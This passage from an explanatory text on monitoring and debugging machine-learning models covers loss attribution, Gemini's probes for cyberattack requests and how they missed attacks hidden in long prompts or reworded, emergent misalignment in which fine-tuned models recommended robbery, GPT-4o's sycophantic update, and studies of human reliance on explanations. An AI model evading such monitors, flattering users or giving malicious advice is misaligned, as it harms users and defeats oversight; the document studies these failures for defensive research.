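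In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compute Shapley values for the model's loss instead of its prediction to get more information from the errors. A feature's value is negative if using it reduced the error and positive if using it increased the error.

The lender's applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments can serve as an example. Treat the score of 0.80 as a prediction of default, where 1 means default and 0 means repayment, and use the squared error as the loss. With neither input known, the lender would predict the average score, 0.38. Averaging over both orders of adding the inputs, as before, gives these contributions:

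| Outcome | Error with no inputs | Debt ratio adds | Missed payments add | Error with both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.384 | −0.098 | −0.246 | 0.040 |
| Repayment | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.640 |

One surprising repayment means little, but if the missed-payments feature increased the model's error on average over the last thousand loans, the lender should find out what happened to the feature.

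Lundberg and colleagues tried this with 147,000 procedures from two hospitals and a model that predicted each procedure's duration from 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two thirds of the way through the dataset, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software error.

The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the loss attribution for the room 6 feature clearly changed from negative to positive. If staff had used the rooms equally often, monitoring each input's distribution would also have missed the swap, because each room's share of procedures would have stayed the same.

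The method also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The error due to the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply but briefly soon after the simulated deployment began. The researchers traced this to a fault in one hospital's record system that had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The other problem developed slowly. A feature marking a treatment for irregular heartbeat reduced the error at first but increased it by the end. New catheters and changes in staffing had made the treatment faster, so the model's predictions for it were out of date.

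These discoveries are better evidence than the planted error, because the researchers already knew where to look for that error. However, the researchers did not report how many of the other features would have raised false alarms. The method also suits hospital procedures much better than three-year loans, because staff know a procedure's length the same day, while lenders may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid.

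### Probes on language models

Operators of a language model can also look for drift in what users write. Nigenda and colleagues describe turning each text into a vector of numbers and measuring its similarity to vectors from the training texts. Operators often have a more urgent question about a single conversation, such as whether a user is seeking help with a cyberattack.

A second language model can monitor each conversation, but if it is about as capable as the main model, this can double the cost of running the service. A probe needs much less computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. Suppose an activation vector has 4,000 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, which takes 4,000 multiplications per token. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications to process the same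 token.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier Google model, as it processed a user's input. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini products.

### Long inputs

The probes used to detect harmful requests to Gemini were trained mostly on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Simple probes failed when a harmful request appeared among large amounts of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

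A probe that averages its scores over every token in a prompt can miss a harmful request in a long prompt, because the ordinary tokens outweigh it. Suppose the probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 5 and each ordinary token a score of −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. A 100-token request on its own averages 5, so the probe flags it. If the same request is part of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −1, and the probe doesn't flag it.

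An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it too missed 88% of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts. Using the highest token score instead of an average prevents dilution but causes more false alarms, because a few harmless tokens in a prompt of 900,000 are likely to get high scores by chance.

Google's researchers tried several designs between these extremes. The one they selected computes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights for simplicity, a window inside the harmful request in the example still averages 5. A window with one stray token scoring 6 and nine ordinary ones averages −0.3, which is below the threshold.

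They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best ones also relied on maximum scores. The table compares some of the results.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Overall weighted error |
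|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Highest token scores (MultiMax) | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
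| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The choice of probe design mattered far more than the random weights each probe starts from. Picking the best of 100 random starts lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average (median 0.3), while replacing the averaged linear probe with the best design lowered it by about four points.

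The overall error depends heavily on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. A probe can therefore have an overall error of 2.6% and still miss a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than every probe, although the researchers write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models they tested. The margins of error are wide, so it is fair to call the best probes comparable to the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

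### Combining a probe with a language model

Attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service gets a million short prompts, of which 100 are attacks. The selected probe misses 8.6% of short attacks, so it would catch about 91. It also flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would add about 7,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 78 would be real, so an operator who blocked every flagged user would mostly block innocent people.

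Google's researchers therefore combined the probe with a language-model classifier in a cascade:

1. If the probe's score is below a lower threshold, the prompt goes through.
2. If the score is above an upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
3. If the score is in between, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade like this could do better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Passing on more prompts eventually raised the error, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts to which it gave very high or very low scores. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but the saving is large enough to matter even if the cascade is only as accurate as Flash.

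Neither method is secure against people who try to evade it. Kramár and colleagues tested both on harmful requests disguised either with publicly known techniques or with new wording from a language model. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the first group and 42% of the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% and 21%. They conclude that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

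### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents so it can filter it out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the system and is the source of the figures here. Goodfire has an interest in good results because it developed the system with Rakuten.

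These probes use the activations of a separate, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the same message as the model that answers the user. A sparse autoencoder turns these activations into features, and a random forest uses the features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Rakuten therefore has to pay to run the smaller model, but it can add more probes at almost no extra cost.

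To protect users' privacy, the developers trained the probes only on invented messages in English and Japanese, then tested them on real ones. Probes that used the autoencoder's features generalized to the real messages much better than probes that used the raw activations. This surprised Goodfire because earlier studies had mostly found no advantage to sparse autoencoders for such tasks. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including the Japanese text and the need to label individual tokens, but hasn't established which matter.

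The autoencoder probe found personal data with an F1 score of 96%. When the developers asked the same small model to find the data, it scored 51%, so its activations contained much more of the relevant information than its answers did. Larger language models performed about as well as the probe but cost more, from 10 times as much for GPT-5 Mini to 500 times as much for Claude Opus 4.1.

The developers also trained a simpler alternative, the much smaller language model DeBERTa, specifically for this task. It matched the autoencoder probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and did better when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire accepts that such a model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that probes let a company add a new category without retraining a whole model or affecting the existing categories.

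### What a probe alarm means

A probe raises an alarm when a model's activations resemble those from the harmful examples in the probe's training data. Monitoring only requires that the information the probe detects be present in the activations, so the probe can work even if the model does not use that information.

An alarm doesn't show what made the prompt look harmful. The probe may be responding partly to the vocabulary of computer security. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless short questions about security and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged more of both, 14% of the short security questions and 20% of the longer conversations, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

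Some monitors show which part of a text raised the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a reviewer can go straight to the ten-token window with the highest score. Rakuten's probe marks the exact words and the type of data, which is enough for a filter. An autoencoder's labelled features might also show which concepts led to the alarm. Goodfire reports that the features its probe uses are easy to interpret, but it hasn't published those results.

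Google's probes read only the user's input, so an alarm doesn't show whether the model would have helped. It also doesn't establish what the user intended, since a security professional and a criminal may ask the same question. A reviewer has to judge intent from the rest of the conversation. Finding out why a model gave a harmful answer requires other methods.

Probes can also become less accurate after release if users' prompts change, as happened with the long prompts. Updating the language model changes the activations that a probe reads, so developers need to test the probe again, and perhaps retrain it, before using it with the new version. They should also keep monitoring probes separate from any used as training rewards.

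## Tracing the cause of a failure

An alarm or a complaint can show that something is wrong without showing the cause. Suppose the lender starts losing money on loans its model approved. The data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the model's inputs, may be broken. The world may have changed since training, so that a pattern the model learned no longer holds. Or the model itself may be at fault. Each cause needs a different repair, and retraining on data from a broken pipeline could build the fault into the next model.

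| Where the fault lies | Example at the lender | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The credit bureau starts counting missed payments over 6 months instead of 12 | Recompute the inputs for some recent applicants from the original records and compare them with what the model received |
| Changed world | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with high debts default more often | Confirm that the model still gets its old score on its old test data, then measure its errors on recent data with correct inputs |
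| Model | A new version gives too little weight to missed payments | Run the previous version on the same recent applicants |

These checks can be slow. A data engineer at a major bank described to Hong and colleagues "doing some worrying for the data scientist" by looking for errors caused by changes in the data stream. Checking two years of history took so much computation that results could take several days. Six interviewees described investigations that led them to parts of the system beyond any single model. The interviewee whose colleague had reused old settings said "the grueling part" was working out which side had the problem and then getting the right people to fix it.

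Explanations of a model's outputs are of limited use when the fault is in the pipeline. If a credit bureau reports one missed payment instead of two, the attributions will correctly show how the model used the wrong number.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. On March 26, it made a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but a bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model therefore lost the record of why it had made earlier edits. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep answers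 short.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, but they were not enough to identify the cause, since either the lower setting or the lost reasoning might produce them.

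Engineers tested the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, by removing lines and measuring the effect of each. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered performance by 3%. Several weeks of earlier testing with a narrower set of evaluations had shown no loss.

### Dividing a drop among causes

When several things change at once, a team may want to know how much each contributed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a change in performance among mechanisms, where a mechanism is the way a variable depends on its direct causes. Their method has three steps:

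1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. This gives a list of mechanisms that may have changed, one per variable.
2. For every subset of mechanisms, estimate how the model would perform if only those had changed.
3. Take Shapley values, treating the mechanisms as the players.

The second step needs data that nobody has, because in reality the mechanisms changed together. The method therefore reweights the old records, so that a record counts for more if it would be more common after the change:

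$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability under the new mechanism}}{\text{probability under the old mechanism}}$$

Classifiers trained to distinguish old records from new ones supply estimates of this ratio.

Suppose 20% of the lender's past applicants had high debts and 40% do now. To estimate the effect of the new inputs alone, each old record counts as 2 if the applicant had high debts and as 0.75 otherwise. Suppose the link from inputs to outcomes has also changed. The model used to be right for 90% of applicants with low debts and 80% of those with high debts, but is now right for 88% and 63%.

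| What changes | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% | 88% |
| Inputs only | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% | 86% |
| Link only | 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 63% | 83% |
| Both | 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 63% | 78% |

Accuracy has fallen by 10 points. Changing the inputs alone lowers it by 2 points, and changing the link alone lowers it by 5. If the inputs change first, they account for 2 points and the link for the other 8. If the link changes first, it accounts for 5 points and the inputs for the other 5. The Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 3.5 points for the inputs and 6.5 for the link. The combined drop is 3 points larger than the sum of the separate drops because the model became much worse at judging high-debt applicants just as their number doubled. The Shapley values split those 3 points equally between the two changes.

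These shares cannot be used to predict how much a repair would improve accuracy. If the lender restored the model's old accuracy within each group, overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 86%, a gain of 8 points instead of 6.5.

### What the method assumes

The causal graph has to come from someone who knows the subject, because data alone can't generally show which variable causes which. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input and one outcome, in which a model's error grows by the same amount whichever causes the other. If the input causes the outcome, the whole increase is due to a change in the input's distribution, and if the outcome causes the input, it is due to a change in the outcome's distribution.

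The method also assumes that the team has observed every variable in the graph, that mechanisms change independently, and that the old data covers every kind of record found in the new data. If no past applicant had a debt ratio above 0.9, no weighting can make the old records represent such applicants.

Even with the right graph, the method can't distinguish a pipeline fault from a real change in the world. If the bureau starts counting missed payments differently, the distribution of that input changes much as it would if borrowers had paid more reliably. If the method attributes a large share of the change to that input, that is a reason to inspect the records.

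Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known changes. Given the correct graph, it attributed the drop to the right mechanisms, whether one or two had changed. In a simpler simulation where only the link from input to outcome changed, the method attributed the drop to two mechanisms when given the wrong graph. The researchers also tried dividing the drop in proportion to SHAP values for the features that had shifted. This failed completely when the change was in how the outcome arises, because SHAP assigns values only to the model's inputs.

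They then trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it in the South. To create a known difference, they removed some older patients from the Midwestern data. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the combined data or on the Southern data alone, which had only 250 records.

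The retraining result is the more convincing evidence. The researchers knew they had changed the age distribution, but nobody knows how much of the gap this caused. For a model that detects tumours in images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss of accuracy to differences in the images rather than differences in how the images relate to the diagnosis. Earlier studies support this, because adapting a model to new images without new diagnoses had improved its accuracy.

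### Emergent misalignment

To find out why a language model misbehaves, investigators can compare it with a closely related model that doesn't. This avoids having to draw a causal graph of everything that shapes the model's answers, which nobody can do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

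Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields stayed aligned, so the bad data was clearly the cause. But this did not explain why wrong advice about cars led a model to recommend robbery.

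A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree when trained on the bad data, so the data was not merely undoing safety training. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in another model, even though it supplies only a score for each answer and no examples of bad answers. This suggested that the model already represented some kind of bad character, which training could strengthen.

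To look for it, the researchers compared the model's internals before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million internal features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, and averaged each feature's activation.
3. They ranked the features by how much their activation had risen and took 1,000 candidates.
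4. They steered the model with each candidate, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
5. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction would ruin its answers, so the researchers limited the steering strength to keep incoherent answers to 10% or less.

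The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Most of the other nine features were related to sarcasm or fiction.

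These results support the plausible explanation that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character. This lowers the loss because it makes bad car advice more likely, but the same character also recommends robbery. However, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some features that became less active relate to helpful assistants and support aligned behaviour.

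### Early warning and repair

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

The model trained on insecure code was surprisingly easy to repair. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers still counted as misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5%, but that model was more likely to write insecure code. Good data from another field therefore seems to suppress the general misbehaviour without fully removing the original fault. The repair does not confirm the persona explanation, since good examples might help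 whatever the internal cause was.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this investigation was relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could grade it automatically and had prompts that produced it. They also had a copy of the model from just before a brief, narrow round of fine-tuning. A developer who discovers a problem after months of varied training may have none of these advantages.

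### From activation to attribution

Ranking features by how much their activation rises can miss the ones that matter, because a feature may become more active without affecting the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank features by an estimate of their effect on the answer. They use only the misbehaving model, and sample a bad and a good answer to the same prompt. For each answer, they estimate how much its loss would rise if a feature's activation returned to its usual average:

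$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations $a$, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d$ is the feature's direction. Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. The estimate is 0.4, so the feature appears to have made that answer more likely. If the estimate for the good answer is 0.1, the difference is 0.3. The researchers average these differences over many pairs of answers and select the 100 features with the highest averages.

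They tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 features could steer the behaviour than when they ranked features by change in activation. The same feature, associated with provocative, extreme language, ranked first both times. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

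The formula is still an approximation because it assumes the gradient stays about the same as the activation changes. If a feature's effect has levelled off, the gradient is near zero, even if removing the feature entirely would change the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore checked their selected features by steering.

### The sycophancy incident

Developers have traced some failures in released models without examining the models' internals. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

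The first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account based on the training changes and the model's behaviour. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

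The usual tests had missed the problem. The model scored well on behaviour tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

Restoring the old version stopped the behaviour, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused it, but does not show which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI could have retrained the model with different combinations of the changes, as in the lender's example, but even three changes would require up to eight versions. OpenAI words its diagnosis cautiously and calls it an early assessment.

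### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more detailed search through training. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The company found the first clue by grouping responses by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

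Investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks, some containing the creature words and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored answers with these words higher. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the personality as in those with it. The company concluded that the habit had spread, probably in part because the model's own answers were reused as later training examples.

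OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The creatures appeared in its output even more often than in GPT-5.4's output without that personality, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to its coding tool.

Orgad and colleagues argue that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from. The goblin investigation suggests that comparing outputs and auditing rewards can explain much of a failure's origin, at least when the training records are available and the behaviour is as easy to count as a word. A sparse autoencoder can help when the pattern is harder to specify. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used one to search the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, and found that specially formatted mathematics prompts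 had taught the model to write "I hope it is correct".

### Why a high attribution is not yet a cause

Attribution can mislead an investigator in several ways. An internal feature may become active because the model is already writing an angry answer, which makes the feature an effect of the behaviour. Two factors may change together when only one causes the failure. The attribution may also rely on an inaccurate approximation. Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the failure goes away.

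| Suspected cause | Evidence that suggests it | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| An input from the pipeline | Its distribution or attribution has changed | Correct the input in stored records and rerun the model |
| A line in the system prompt | Complaints began after the company added it | Remove only that line and repeat the tests |
| An internal feature | It is more active in the failing model | Lower it in the failing model, and compare with lowering random features |
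| Training examples or a reward | The examples resemble the behaviour, or the reward favours it | Retrain without them, and compare with removing random examples |

Raising an internal feature in a healthy model can show that the feature is able to produce a behaviour, while lowering it in the failing model tests whether that model depends on it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did both in four open models. Raising one feature in Gemma 3 made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. But in two of the four models, lowering the feature that had produced the most misalignment did not consistently repair the fine-tuned versions, so those features were probably not the main cause of misalignment in every fine-tuned version.

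The same study found no correlation between how much a feature's activation had risen and how well the feature steered the model. Choosing features by their descriptions worked better. In the three models with a random baseline, features chosen this way produced misalignment rates of 2% to 5% on average, compared with 0.2% or less for features drawn at random from those whose activation had risen most.

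Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features back to pretraining. Among a million web documents, those that activated the features most strongly included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. They also used a language model to turn the documents into questions and answers. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers based on random documents.

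So both the content and the form of the documents matter. But this does not show that such documents created the features, and the researchers call their attribution correlational. A direct test would be to add or remove the documents during pretraining, which they did not have the resources to do.

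## Explanations for people who decide with a model's help

An engineer tracing a failure can rerun the model with altered inputs. A loan officer with an applicant waiting usually has only a score and perhaps an explanation, and must either follow the score or overrule it. Clinicians given a suggested diagnosis and chatbot users given an answer face the same choice. An explanation helps these people if it leads them to overrule more of the model's wrong outputs without overruling more of its correct ones.

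### Measuring appropriate reliance

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. People rely on a model appropriately if they can tell right outputs from wrong ones and act accordingly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish appropriate reliance from trust, an attitude that researchers often measure with questionnaires. An officer may trust a model because it usually agrees with them, even if they have never caught one of its errors.

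The accuracy of people's final decisions isn't a good measure either. Suppose the lender's model gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications, and its officers decide as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Right decisions in total | 76 | 80 |

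Accuracy rises by four points, but the officers now catch only 8 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. They have become more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. If the model were right on only half of the applications, the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy from 70% to 65%. Researchers therefore score decisions separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

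*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. Participants relied appropriately on the AI in 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall advice, and in 63.9% when they also saw explanations. The group that saw explanations followed the AI more often but was no better at telling right advice from wrong. Because the AI was right on 75% of trials, following it more often was enough to raise the rate of appropriate reliance.

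Most studies also ask people to decide once before they see the model's advice and again afterwards. This was the design in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It separates people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model all along, and it allows two further measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first decisions followed by right advice}}$$

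$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose an officer is wrong at first on 20 applications where the model is right, and switches to the model's answer on 15 of them. The officer's relative AI reliance is 75%. If the officer is right at first on 10 applications where the model is wrong, and keeps the original answer on 6, relative self-reliance is 60%. An explanation can raise one measure and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw example-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

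### Explanations and acceptance

In many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI improves their results, but using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

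Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with phrases highlighted in the review or a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

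On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Accuracy was 88% when they saw highlighted phrases as well. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

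Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and they learned the right answer after each one, so they may have become wary of the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

The researchers also tried better explanations, replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a person, but accuracy did not significantly improve. Participants still liked the new highlights. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one version of them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose an explanation.

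### Transparent models and missed errors

A readable model avoids the risk that an explanation misdescribes it, but people may still fail to notice its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave nearly identical predictions, so differences in behaviour came from the way the model was presented.

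People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-feature black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who didn't.

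Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Those participants corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

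The weights were still useful, because the researchers had used them to work out which apartments the model would misprice. A reviewer with time to study a model can do the same, but someone pricing one apartment mainly needs to notice the third bathroom.

### Clinicians and biased models

The participants in those experiments were laypeople, and professionals might make better use of explanations. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

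| Help from the AI | Change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet the explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that the clinicians had lost. The margin of error runs from about three points worse to seven points better, so the difference may be due to chance, but a modest benefit is still possible.

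Explanations also added little when the AI was helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. The researchers tested this on 731 people solving mazes. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that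 exit, and the path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, because following a line takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size. It did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. The same path written out as "left, up, right" did not help. When the researchers changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

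These results help explain why the experiments differ. The path through the maze helps people check the answer, because anyone who sees it cross a wall knows that the exit is wrong. Most of the other explanations describe what influenced the model. Someone who sees the highlighted words in a beer review still has to read the review, and a clinician who sees that a model relied on bone density still has to make the diagnosis. An explanation that doesn't make checking easier can still make an answer more persuasive.

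The theory fits the earlier results, but the researchers tested it only on mazes. They made sure that every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw, whereas few wrong diagnoses come with a flaw so obvious.

### Results across many studies

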